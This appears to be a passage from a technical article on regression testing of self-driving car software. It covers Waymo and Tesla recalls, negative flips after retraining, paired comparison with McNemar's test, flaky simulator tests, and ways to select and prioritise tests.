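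This sequence differs from the one in the recall report. The car stopped and stayed stopped until a person gave it wrong information, and nothing in the account suggests that it was trying to clear the way for the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, which could include the design of the prompt or the agent's view of the scene as well as the wrong answer. A simulation can't reproduce this failure if remote assistance always answers correctly, so a tester would have to include wrong and late answers among the conditions that vary.

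Later in 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported that the regulator also wants to find out what caused the later incidents. The hotfix may have been incomplete, or it may have removed one cause and left others, such as wrong advice given remotely.

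### False braking after a chip woke up

On 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 2021.36.5.2 to a limited group of customers with early access to its Full Self-Driving (Beta) driver assistance. Tesla reported 11,704 affected vehicles in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

The release introduced a fault in the communication between two onboard chips. The fault occurred when a car woke from Sentry Mode or Summon Standby Mode, during which one of the chips sleeps to save power. The neural networks that process video on that chip could then run less consistently than they should. When other vehicles were present, the networks could output negative velocities for them, which could trigger false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, though Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the fault.

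Tesla doesn't explain how irregular running produced wrong velocities, but a simplified example shows how timing could do this. Suppose a program measures the gap to the car ahead every 0.1 seconds and divides the change by 0.1 to get the closing speed. At a true closing speed of 2 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.2 metres each time. If two measurements go missing, the next one comes after 0.3 seconds and the gap has shrunk by 0.6 metres. If the program still divides by 0.1, it gets a closing speed of 6 m/s. With 10 metres between the cars, the calculated time to collision falls from 5 seconds to 1.7, although both cars are driving as before.

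Customers began reporting false braking on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release on cars that had not installed it. On the affected cars, Tesla switched off the warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. By evening, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a correction. They tested it overnight, began sending it out on Monday and decided on a recall on Tuesday. When Tesla filed the report on 29 October, all but 17 of the vehicles had the corrected version or a later one.

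Neither Waymo nor Tesla states in its recall report what its tests before release covered, so it is unclear from the reports whether the companies had no suitable test, had one that the software passed, or saw a failure and misjudged it. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for every test and simulation related to passing school buses, and for every relevant design change since March 2020.

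### Modules that depend on each other's errors

In Waymo's case, a change in prediction altered what a planning feature did. This can happen even when the new module is better than the old one. For example, a detector might always report pedestrians 1 metre closer than they are. Engineers tune the planner until the car stops 3 metres from real pedestrians, which is 2 metres from their reported position. If a new detector removes the error, the car stops 2 metres from real pedestrians and fails a 2.5-metre requirement that the old version met.

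An engineer could retune the planner in this example, but retraining later modules doesn't always help. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call a change a self-defeating improvement if it makes one model better by that model's own measure but makes a later model worse, even after the later one is retrained. They produced one using images from KITTI, a collection of recordings for self-driving car research.

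Their system estimates depth from a pair of cameras. It measures the disparity, which is how far an object shifts between the left and right images, and then calculates

depth = *C* / disparity,

where *C* is a constant that depends on the cameras. Detectors for cars and pedestrians use the result. Wu and colleagues trained one depth model to minimise errors in metres and another to minimise errors in disparity. They used the average disparity error as the test, and the second model was better, at 1.21 compared with 1.28. They then trained the detectors separately for each depth model. The table gives the detectors' average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding more objects with fewer false detections.

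| Detector | With the first depth model | With the "better" depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

These scores are for three-dimensional boxes. Scored from above instead, the last detector also got worse, from 50.49 to 48.29.

The fall for cars comes from how error is measured. If *C* is 400 (an invented value), an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels and one 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. If the measured disparity is one pixel too low, the near object is placed 0.26 metres too far away and the distant one 4.4 metres too far. Training that counts every pixel of error equally therefore does little to reduce the larger distance errors for faraway objects, and most of the cars were relatively far away.

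The pedestrian scores are more surprising, because Wu and colleagues counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model was more accurate. But they had trained the detectors on pedestrians at all distances. They suspected that noisier data on distant people made it harder for the detectors to learn what a person looks like, so they trained them again on nearby pedestrians only. The new depth model then raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14, which is good evidence for their explanation. However, the experiment tested research detectors on recorded images, and doesn't measure how often the same thing happens in commercial cars.

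Wu and colleagues also describe how a system can lose information when its parts become more alike. Suppose one detector uses the camera and another uses lidar, and each finds some pedestrians the other misses. If an update makes the camera detector right more often but wrong in the same cases as the lidar detector, a program that combines them may miss more pedestrians than before.

They attribute such effects to learned models having no explicit specification. Nobody can state exactly which mistakes a pedestrian detector may make, so later modules adapt to the ones it does make.

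### What a retrained network can lose

Retraining can also cause regressions within a single network. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a case that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. A positive flip goes the other way. The negative flip rate is

NFR = (number of negative flips) / (number of cases).

Suppose the old network misjudges 500 of 10,000 images. The new one corrects 250 of those but misjudges 150 that the old one got right. It makes 400 errors in total, so the error rate falls from 5% to 4%, while the negative flip rate is 1.5%. An engineer who looks only at the error rate sees the improvement but misses the 150 new errors.

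These losses happen because the software uses the same weights in many situations. For example, an invented detector has only two weights. It scores each object for upright shape and for movement, and reports a pedestrian if the weighted sum is at least 1. With the old weights, 1.0 for shape and 0.5 for movement, the car brakes for people on posters. So engineers retrain the detector with pictures of posters, and the weights become 0.8 and 0.9.

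| Object | Shape | Movement | Old sum | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a poster | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Person walking | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| Person waiting at the kerb | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.99 |

The new detector does not flag the poster and detects the walking person with higher confidence, but it misses the person at the kerb. A real network has millions of weights or more, and nobody can tell from them which people it will now miss.

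Adding new examples to the old ones doesn't prevent this. According to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), the straightforward procedure of training again from the same starting network on all the old and new data produces a network that classifies better overall but has a high negative flip rate. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories, as when a detector has to start telling electric scooters from bicycles. In extreme cases, the flips include examples that the network had classified with high confidence, so retesting only the doubtful ones isn't safe.

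These papers concern classification, and a negative flip doesn't necessarily change how the car drives. If the detector misses a person in one image but finds them in the next, a tenth of a second later, the car may brake just as well.

### Settings and maps

A developer can also alter how a car drives without changing its driving software. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable flood water on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it responded that same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, while it worked on a permanent remedy. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

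This was a precaution, not a regression, but comparing the old and new program code would miss such a change. Closing one road on the map sends cars down others, where they may meet different junctions. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Apollo did not change between lanes whose centres were more than 3.8 metres apart. A small correction to the map, such as moving a lane's centre by 10 centimetres after the road is remeasured, could therefore make the same software stop where it used to change lanes.

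### Does every update need every test?

Jiang and colleagues argue that the effects of even a small edit can spread through the whole driving system. They still recommend rerunning only a relevant selection of tests after each update, because they consider rerunning every test prohibitively expensive.

The argument that testing takes too long is stronger for some kinds of test than for others. The 100,000 simulated pedestrian crossings would take one machine 23 days, but a thousand machines could finish them in 33 minutes. Tests on the car's own computer are harder to multiply because each needs a physical test rig. With ten rigs, the same crossings would take more than two days. Tests on tracks and public roads are slower still.

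Waiting can also be dangerous. While Tesla's engineers tested their correction, some customers were driving without emergency braking. Waymo began installing its hotfix six days after deciding on it, and its cars received citations until shortly before the installation was finished. A rule requiring several weeks of testing for every change would have kept both defects on the road longer.

Developers who want to run fewer tests can try to isolate the modules. A program that chooses the colours on the passengers' screen shouldn't need a driving test if it runs on its own computer, sends nothing to the driving software and can't slow it down. For learned modules, Wu and colleagues suggest tighter interfaces as a partial remedy. One option is calibration, which adjusts a detector's confidence so that about 80% of the objects it rates as 80% likely to be pedestrians really are pedestrians. A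 planner can then use the number the same way after an update. Calibration limits the disruption but doesn't rule it out, because the new detector may be wrong about different objects than the old one was.

The other approach is change impact analysis. Engineers draw a diagram showing which parts use the outputs of which others, follow the arrows from the changed part, and rerun the tests for every part they reach. This works well for a simple program like the web shop.

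For Waymo's release, such a diagram would presumably have had an arrow from the prediction of other road users to the feature for priority vehicles. But nearly everything a planner does depends on those predictions, so the analysis would also have correctly flagged merging, overtaking and turning left, and would have excluded very little. It also identifies parts of the software rather than situations on the road, so an engineer told to retest the priority feature might well check whether the car makes way for a bus pulling out, but never try a bus that has stopped for children.

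In closed-loop driving, modules also affect each other through the outside world. A new brake controller comes last in the chain and sends nothing back to perception, but if it brakes slightly later, the car ends up in a different place and its cameras record a different view. In principle, any change that affects the car's movement can affect every module. An engineer who leaves out tests has to argue that the effect is too small to matter, and that argument needs evidence from driving.

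The analysis could miss the connection between Tesla's defect and emergency braking, because a diagram of how data flow between programs may not include a chip waking from sleep. Rerunning every test might have missed it too. If every simulation starts with both chips awake, even a million scenarios with varied weather and traffic won't trigger the fault. Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault reliably once they knew the sequence of events, so a single test that put the car to sleep, woke it and then drove it near other vehicles would probably have caught it.

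Neither case therefore shows that rerunning every test is a sufficient safeguard, and the delays are a reason not to require it before every urgent repair. Both cases do support testing how the complete system drives after any change that can affect its driving, including changes to timing, settings and maps. Developers who skip these tests should be able to show that the change is isolated, and the small size of an edit doesn't prove that. A retrained network usually has no smaller part that can be isolated, because training may have changed all of its weights.

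Correcting how the software drives in one situation can also change how it drives in others. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo's recall of 3,871 robotaxis that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. On 18 May 2026, seven of them drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zones, had put avoiding other hazards first, or both. Waymo doesn't link the defect to any one release, so it isn't known to be a regression. But the remedy included giving construction zones more priority over other hazards. That could affect driving wherever the two coincide, such as when a lorry has stopped just before a row of cones, so tests of construction zones without other hazards can't establish that the correction is safe.

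## How is a new version compared with the old one?

Engineers check whether an update has made the driving worse anywhere by running the old and new versions through the same scenarios and comparing the results scenario by scenario. This is called paired testing. Both versions get the same road, weather and road users, generated from the same seeds, with all random values drawn before the run begins. A difference in the result should therefore come from the software.

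The simulator and the pass criteria must stay the same too. If the team has corrected the simulator since testing the old version, it can't compare the stored results with new ones and has to run the old version again. Rerunning 10,000 scenarios that take 20 seconds each adds about 56 hours on one machine.

### Four possible outcomes

Either version can pass or fail each scenario, which gives four possible outcomes. Here are invented results for 10,000 scenarios:

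| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,590 | 40 |
| Old version fails | 70 | 300 |

The old version failed 370 scenarios and the new one 340, so the failure rate fell from 3.7% to 3.4%. Both versions had the same result in 9,890 scenarios, so which is better depends on the other 110, of which 70 are improvements and 40 are possible regressions. The 40 correspond to the negative flips of a retrained network, except that each is a whole drive instead of an image.

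McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, checks whether chance could explain the difference between 40 and 70. If the versions were equally good, each of the 110 scenarios would be as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like 110 tosses of a coin. With *b* for the number that went from pass to fail and *c* for the number that went from fail to pass, the statistic is

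(*c* − *b*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (70 − 40)² / 110 = 900/110 ≈ 8.2.

Two equally good versions would produce a value above 3.84 in 5% of comparisons and above 8.2 in about 0.4%. The new version is therefore better overall on these scenarios.

Without pairing, the same failure counts would be much weaker evidence. If each version had driven a separate set of 10,000 random scenarios, the difference of 30 failures would have a standard error of 26, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

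However, McNemar's test gives every scenario the same weight. The 70 improvements might be scenarios where the car no longer crosses a solid line, while the 40 regressions might include some where it now hits a pedestrian. An engineer still has to inspect all 40 regressions, some of which the test oracle may have wrongly marked as failures.

The test also treats the scenarios as independent, which generated scenarios often aren't. Kim and colleagues, for example, traced the 520 Apollo failures they found to 15 causes. If the 110 changed results came in groups of ten near-copies, there would be only 7 distinct improvements and 4 distinct regressions. The statistic would then be 9/11, or about 0.8, which is no evidence that either version is better. It makes sense to group the changed scenarios by cause before calculating the statistic.

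The choice of scenarios also matters. A set without stopped school buses would not have revealed Waymo's regression. A set containing only scenarios that the old version failed can't reveal any regressions, because a regression is a failure in a scenario that the old version passed.

Comparing only passes and failures also hides a loss of margin. If the old version stopped 3 metres short of a pedestrian and the new one stops 0.3 metres short, both may pass. Engineers can find such cases by subtracting the new version's robustness from the old one's in each scenario and looking at the largest drops.

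### Why a recording favours the old version

Log replay is a good paired test of perception because both versions receive the same recorded sensor data. But from the point where the new version would have driven differently, the recording no longer matches what its sensors would have measured.

In a hypothetical recording, the old version drives at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) for one second and then brakes at 4 m/s². Given the same recording, the new version brakes at that rate immediately. After two seconds, its car would be 6 metres behind the recorded one and travelling at 3.1 m/s, but the recorded images still come from a car travelling at 7.1 m/s. Because the images don't reflect the earlier braking, the new version may brake harder, which an engineer could mistake for over-reaction.

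Replay can also hide a regression. Suppose the new version doesn't detect the pedestrian at first and so doesn't brake. The recorded car slows down anyway, because the old version was driving it, and the pedestrian stays at a safe distance in the images. If the new version detects the pedestrian two seconds after the old one began to brake, it appears to have done so in time. On the road, its car would by then have been 8 metres further forward than the recorded car.

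Scoring each version by how closely its commands match the recording makes the bias worse. The old version gets a nearly perfect score on its own drives, while a new version loses points for every difference, including improvements.

Engineers can still use replay to find when the two versions' outputs begin to differ, then continue from there in closed-loop simulation. The switch has to come early because if one version brakes 4 m/s² harder than the other, their positions differ by half a metre after half a second.

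### Different results from the same test

In closed-loop simulation, the car's position and the sensor data stay consistent with each other, but a test may give different results when repeated. Engineers call such a test flaky. Suppose the old and new versions are equally good, and each fails every one of the 10,000 scenarios at random 5% of the time. The chance that the old version passes a scenario and the new one fails it is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, so one paired run produces about 475 false regressions and about 475 false improvements.

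These false changes go equally in both directions, so they don't favour either version in McNemar's test, but they can hide a real difference. If the 40 real regressions and 70 real improvements occurred among scenarios that were otherwise this flaky, about 1,050 results would change instead of 110. The expected difference would still be 30, so the statistic would be about 900/1,050, or 0.9, instead of 8.2. An engineer would have to find the 40 real regressions among more than 500 apparent ones.

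Flaky tests can also make a new version look better than the old one when it isn't. If a developer tests the new version only on scenarios that the old version failed once, 95% of the scenarios that failed at random will pass, even if the software hasn't changed. Rerunning the old version on the same scenarios would reveal this.

### How often simulations disagree with themselves

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, tested TransFuser++, a learned driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They split 25 benchmark routes into 128 scenarios that took about five minutes each and ran every scenario ten times. They called 40 scenarios (31.3%) potentially flaky because the number of violations of at least one kind differed between runs.

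In one scenario, the car met a red car at a four-way stop. In some runs it got through safely, in some it hit the other car, and in others the two blocked each other. In another scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but the CARLA simulator recorded anything from zero to five collisions. The driving looked the same in every run, so the problem was in how the simulator counted collisions. The researchers suspected a known fault in the collision sensor.

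The 31.3% figure can include tests that never switch between pass and fail, because a scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts as flaky under this definition even though it always fails. But ten runs miss many rare failures. A scenario that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten.

The researchers also ran 200 scenarios with a different driving system in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, and found none that were flaky. They had to reset the simulator explicitly before each scenario because it didn't initialise properly when several ran in sequence.

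The problem persisted in a newer version of CARLA. In a follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 short scenarios ten times each and found that 96 (43.6%) were flaky by the same definition. Collisions with other vehicles and driving too slowly varied most between runs. In MetaDrive, 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky.

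They also compared the sensor data and driving commands of repeated runs and reported that the similarity in CARLA fell below 10% within 12 seconds. This figure makes the runs look more different than they were, because the measure multiplies the similarities of all the observations and commands so far, which is about 480 numbers after 12 seconds. If each were 99.5%, the product would be 9%. More than half of the scenarios still had the same violations in all ten runs.

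The share of flaky tests, which switch between pass and fail when repeated, varies greatly between set-ups. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) tested five combinations of driving system and simulator, using CARLA and BeamNG. Between 1% and 74% of tests were flaky, depending on the set-up and the requirement. The set-up that checked only lane keeping had the fewest flaky tests. Pylot, which has separate modules, had considerably fewer than the end-to-end system Transfuser.

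### Where the variation comes from

A simulator may vary its results on purpose, for example by randomly dropping lidar points, and fixing the random seed makes this variation repeatable. Unintended variation is harder to control. For example, the simulator CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which is made for games and films, where smooth pictures matter more than identical results.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) examines several causes of variation between simulation runs. One is parallel computing, in which the processor works on many tasks at once and may finish them in a different order each time. Because computers round their results, doing the same additions in a different order can change the total. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives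 0.6. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding alone doesn't make a simulation vary, since the same operations in the same order give the same error every time.

Another cause is the time step, the interval at which the simulator updates positions. Some games make each step as long as the previous picture took to compute, so steps are longer when the computer is busy. If a simple simulator moves a car at the speed it had at the start of each step, a car braking from 50 km/h travels 35 centimetres further with 0.1-second steps than with 0.05-second steps.

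A program may also schedule events by the computer's clock instead of simulated time. Osikowicz and colleagues give the example of a slow machine that takes 10 seconds to simulate one second and a fast one that takes 2. If a pedestrian steps out after 4 seconds on the computer's clock, this happens 0.4 seconds into the simulation on the slow machine and 2 seconds into it on the fast one.

Small differences like these can grow. If a car is a few centimetres further back at a junction, another driver may go first, which changes everything that follows. In tests with vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA, Chance and colleagues found that paths deviated from their average by up to 59 centimetres. The deviation stayed within 1 centimetre, their limit for acceptable tests, only when the computer ran at no more than 75% of capacity and the simulation stopped at the first collision.

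In their follow-up, Osikowicz and colleagues found that repeated runs diverged within the first three sets of sensor data in 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios. They concluded that fixing how CARLA starts a scenario could make the simulator much more repeatable. That is plausible, but they looked for the first difference in each scenario, and an early difference can hide other causes that would have appeared later.

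### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to make the simulator repeatable by fixing the seeds and the time step, using simulated time throughout, and restarting the simulator between scenarios. This reduces computing speed. For example, a developer who keeps every machine below 75% of its capacity needs about a third more machines for the same work.

Even in a perfectly repeatable simulator, repeating one exact scenario can give a misleading comparison between versions. Two versions rarely drive exactly alike, and a harmless difference of a few centimetres, like a rounding error, can change who goes first at a junction. The old version might then pass every time and the new one fail every time, even though both would collide in 5% of runs if the encounter were varied slightly. To compare them properly, an engineer has to make such variations, for instance by moving the other car's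 starting point, and measure how often each version fails.

Some researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and excludes them from its dataset. This removes few tests, but they can include the scenarios that matter most. Amini and colleagues show a car that narrowly avoids a bicycle in one run and hits it in another, and both runs look realistic. A car that hits a bicycle in some runs has a safety problem, and discarding the test hides it. They also show a run in which the car leaves the road, crosses a car park and crashes into a building for no apparent reason. That run should be checked for a simulator fault before anyone attributes the crash to the driving software.

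Rerunning a failed test and accepting the first pass is worse than discarding the test. A car that collides in half of all runs has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three runs.

A better approach is to rerun the scenarios that went from pass to fail with both versions and compare failure rates. The flaky example has about 515 of these. Running each one ten more times with each version adds 10,300 simulations, about half as many as the original comparison. At 20 seconds each, they take 57 hours on one machine. Ten reruns are enough to identify a scenario that the new version fails every time, because a scenario that still fails only 5% of the time would fail five or more of them about once in 16,000 cases.

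Smaller regressions take many more runs to find. Suppose an update raises a scenario's failure rate from 5% to 20%. If engineers treat two or more failures in ten reruns as a regression, they miss 38% of such cases and wrongly flag about 40 of the 475 scenarios whose failure rate hasn't changed. Detecting this increase 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 75 runs of each version. One machine would need 18 days to do this for all 515 scenarios.

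Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking for flakiness before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each. At five minutes per run, this takes 25 hours. They say every test in the main experiment should ideally run several times too. At the same speed, running 10,000 scenarios ten times each on two versions would take nearly two years on one machine, or 17 hours on a thousand machines.

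To reduce reruns, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a flaky test from a single run. On three set-ups, the classifiers reached F1 scores of 85%, 82% and 96%, well above those of a simpler method that needed at least two runs. Developers could rerun only the tests that a classifier flags. But training the classifier requires repeated runs, and a new version may be flaky in different scenarios, so the classifier could save fewer reruns with each update.

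*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that there are few ways to deal with flaky tests other than discarding them. It describes one alternative, which puts more trust in results when two simulators agree.

Once reruns have confirmed a regression, an engineer has to find its cause, which is difficult in a long scenario with twenty road users. Delta debugging shortens a failing test automatically. It removes part of the test, runs the rest, and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. It stops when removing any single remaining element would make the test pass. One run isn't enough to judge a flaky test. If a shortened test fails only half the time, it may pass on a single run, and the program may wrongly conclude that it removed something essential.

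Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, compare repeated runs of a shortened test with repeated runs of the original. Their faster methods shorten a test provisionally and repeat the runs only to confirm a step. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they contained less that could vary. Valle and colleagues used a lift system and a small mobile robot, so it isn't known how well this works for cars in traffic.

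### Searching for scenarios where two versions differ

A fixed set of scenarios reveals only the regressions that occur in those scenarios. An ordinary search for failures in the new version mixes regressions with flaws that the old version already had. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes CoCoMagic, a program that searches for scenarios in which two versions behave differently.

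CoCoMagic uses metamorphic relations to judge the driving. Each test combines a scenario with a change to it, such as added fog or another pedestrian. Both versions drive the original and the changed scenario, so one test takes four simulations. The program then calculates how far each version violated the relation. If the relation requires the speed to stay the same, the violation is

*E* = average of (|speed in the original − speed in the changed scenario| − tolerance),

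where the average covers matching moments in the two runs. A negative *E* means that the version met the relation, and the program counts it as zero. The test's score is the difference between the two versions:

score = |max(*E*_new, 0) − max(*E*_old, 0)|.

Here are three invented tests with a tolerance of 1 m/s:

| | Speed change, old version | Speed change, new version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
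| The update made the driving worse | 0.6 m/s | 3.0 m/s | 2.0 |
| The update made the driving better | 3.0 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 2.0 |
| Both versions have the same flaw | 3.0 m/s | 3.0 m/s | 0 |

Flaws that both versions share don't affect the score, as intended. The score doesn't distinguish improvements from regressions, so an engineer has to check which version did worse. It can also miss a regression. If the new version drives 10 km/h too fast in both the original and the changed scenario, its speed is the same in both, and the score is zero.

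There are very many possible tests, so CoCoMagic splits the search between a population of scenarios and a population of changes. It pairs scenarios with changes, simulates the pairs and gives each member the highest score it achieved with any partner. Using the highest score instead of the average keeps a change that reveals a severe difference in only one scenario. The program then combines and mutates the highest-scoring members, as in other evolutionary searches. For each population, it also stores the best member and several that differ strongly from those already stored, so that the search doesn't converge on one kind of test.

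To keep the tests realistic, CoCoMagic compares each one with situations that the system has met while driving and penalises it if it is too far from the nearest. But only one half of a test has to be close, so a familiar street scene satisfies the constraint even if the change applied to it is far-fetched. Yousefizadeh and colleagues collect the situations by running the system in simulation, so the tests resemble real traffic only as far as those simulations do.

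After the search, a method called RuleFit summarises what the tests with large differences have in common. It grows decision trees, turns their branches into if-then rules, and keeps a small number of rules that predict the score well. An invented example is that the difference increases when fog is dense and a cyclist is ahead. Such a rule helps engineers decide where to look, but they still have to find the faulty part of the software, because the rule only describes the conditions in which the versions differ.

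Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested CoCoMagic on one driving system, InterFuser, in one simulator, CARLA. They report that it found more distinct and severe differences than the search methods they compared it with. The method is slow, since 1,000 tests require 4,000 simulations, which take 22 hours at 20 seconds each. A search that keeps the largest differences will also tend to keep differences caused by randomness in the simulator, so anyone who uses it in a simulator as variable as CARLA should rerun the tests it finds before treating the differences as regressions.

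### Testing each scenario in several configurations

A test result may also depend on a setting that the tester chose without much thought, such as how many images per second the software receives. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, propose running every test in four configurations and counting how many it passes. Their method, TetraState, sorts tests into these classes:

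| Configurations passed | Class |
|---|---|
| 4 | Consistent pass |
| 3 | Configuration-dependent pass |
| 2 | Inconclusive |
| 1 | Configuration-dependent fail |
| 0 | Consistent fail |

An engineer compares each test's class before and after an update. A test that drops from four passes to three has regressed, even though it still passes by majority vote. These tests aren't flaky, because each configuration gives the same result every time.

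Huo and colleagues tested two video world models, V-JEPA 2 from Meta and Cosmos 3 Nano from Nvidia, rather than driving software. Video world models are networks trained to predict how a scene will develop. Each of the 506 tests paired a physically possible video with an impossible one, such as a video of a solid object passing through a barrier. The model passed if it rated the possible video as more plausible. The four configurations gave the model different numbers of frames.

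The regression experiment used only V-JEPA 2, and the researchers changed the test program around the model rather than the model. While checking the code, they had found that the program included meaningless zeros when it averaged the model's errors. Correcting this raised the accuracy by majority vote from 48.3% to 48.5%. Yet 11 tests changed class, with 6 improving and 5 regressing. Eight of the 11 went from four passes to none or the reverse.

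The other revision deliberately changed how much of each video the model used. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, but the number of tests with a correct majority fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose only because it excludes inconclusive tests, which had increased in number. Of the 214 tests that changed class, 114 were regressions and 100 were improvements. McNemar's statistic is 14²/214, or about 0.9, which is too small to be evidence of an overall change in either direction. Comparing only majority verdicts would have missed 43 of the regressions.

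V-JEPA 2 chose correctly about half the time on this benchmark, which is no better than guessing. A model that can barely tell the videos apart may change its answers more easily than one that performs well, so the share of tests that changed is weak evidence about driving software. Huo and colleagues also devised the comparison after seeing both revisions, and they acknowledge that two cases don't establish how well the comparison detects faults.

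Running each scenario at several levels of a condition, such as light, could reveal differences between two versions of driving software. For example, a developer might simulate a pedestrian crossing at four light levels, from noon to late dusk, and find that the old version stops in time at all four and the new one at only three. A test at noon alone would show no change. For 10,000 scenarios, testing both versions at four light levels would take 80,000 simulations instead of 20,000, not counting reruns to check for inconsistent results.

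The experiment with the zeros is also a reason to record the version of the test program with each result. If a developer changes the driving software and the simulator in the same week, either change could cause a difference between the old and new results. Running both versions of the software in the new simulator isolates the effect of the software change, and running the old software in both simulators shows what the simulator change did.

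## Which tests are rerun when there is no time for all of them?

At 20 seconds per simulation, running 10,000 scenarios on two versions takes 111 hours on one machine, and rerunning the flaky tests adds to that. A team that changes its software every day can't wait that long for each result. The 2021 version of *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* distinguishes three ways to get results sooner. Test selection picks the tests that are relevant to a change. Test suite reduction removes redundant tests. Test prioritisation keeps all the tests but starts with those most likely to reveal a fault.

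Prioritisation carries the least risk, because even a badly ordered set of tests reveals every failure if it runs to the end. Wrongly skipping a test during selection hides a failure in one update, while wrongly deleting it during reduction can hide failures in every later update too.

### A score for the order

Researchers usually score an order by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD). With *n* tests and *m* faults,

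APFD = 1 − (sum of *TF*) / (*nm*) + 1/(2*n*),

where *TF* is the position of the first test that reveals a given fault. Suppose there are five tests, and the tests in positions 1 and 3 each reveal one fault. The score is 1 − 4/10 + 1/10 = 0.7. In reverse order, the same tests are in positions 5 and 3, and the score is 1 − 8/10 + 1/10 = 0.3. If only one test reveals each fault, a random order averages 0.5.

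Even a perfect order scores less than 1. In this example, the best score is 0.8, when the first two tests reveal the faults. Many experiments count every failing test as a separate fault, which makes the best possible score 1 − *m*/(2*n*). If 40% of the tests fail, a perfect order scores 0.8. If only 2% fail, it scores 0.99, so an APFD of 0.8 would be mediocre.

APFD also treats all tests as equally long. For example, in five minutes a machine might run either one long test with a 10% chance of failing or fifteen 20-second tests with a 2% chance each. The short tests reveal 0.3 failures on average and the long one 0.1, but APFD is higher on average when the long test goes first. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a variant that uses accumulated simulation time instead of each test's position in the order.

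### Predicting failures from the shape of the road

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* presents SDC-Scissor, a tool that tries to predict whether a test will fail before running it. In each test, a simulated car has to stay in its lane on a single flat road in sunny weather. The tool trains a classifier on the road geometry and results of tests that have already run. The classifier then labels each remaining test "safe" or "unsafe" from its road's geometry alone, and the tool runs only those predicted to be unsafe.

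The most stable classifier, a logistic model, correctly predicted whether a test would fail in 70% of cases. Of the tests it selected, 65% failed, and it selected 80% of all the failing tests. These figures imply that nearly half the tests failed. Out of 1,000 tests with 475 failures, the classifier would select about 585 tests, which would include 380 of the failures and miss the other 95. An earlier version of the paper reported an accuracy of up to 93.4%.

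Most of a developer's regression tests pass, which makes prediction less useful. In the previous section's invented comparison, the new version failed 340 of 10,000 scenarios. With the same error rates, the tool would select about 4,000 scenarios, of which 93% would pass, and it would miss 68 of the 340 failures.

The classifier also selects roads by their shape, which doesn't depend on what an update changed. Unless someone retrains it, it selects the same roads after a change to the brakes as after a change to the cameras. The researchers tested two driving programs, neither of which had an earlier version, so they couldn't measure how well the tool finds regressions. A classifier trained on one program did worse on the other. Two versions of the same program are probably more alike than those two programs, but nobody can tell in advance how accurate the classifier will be after an update.

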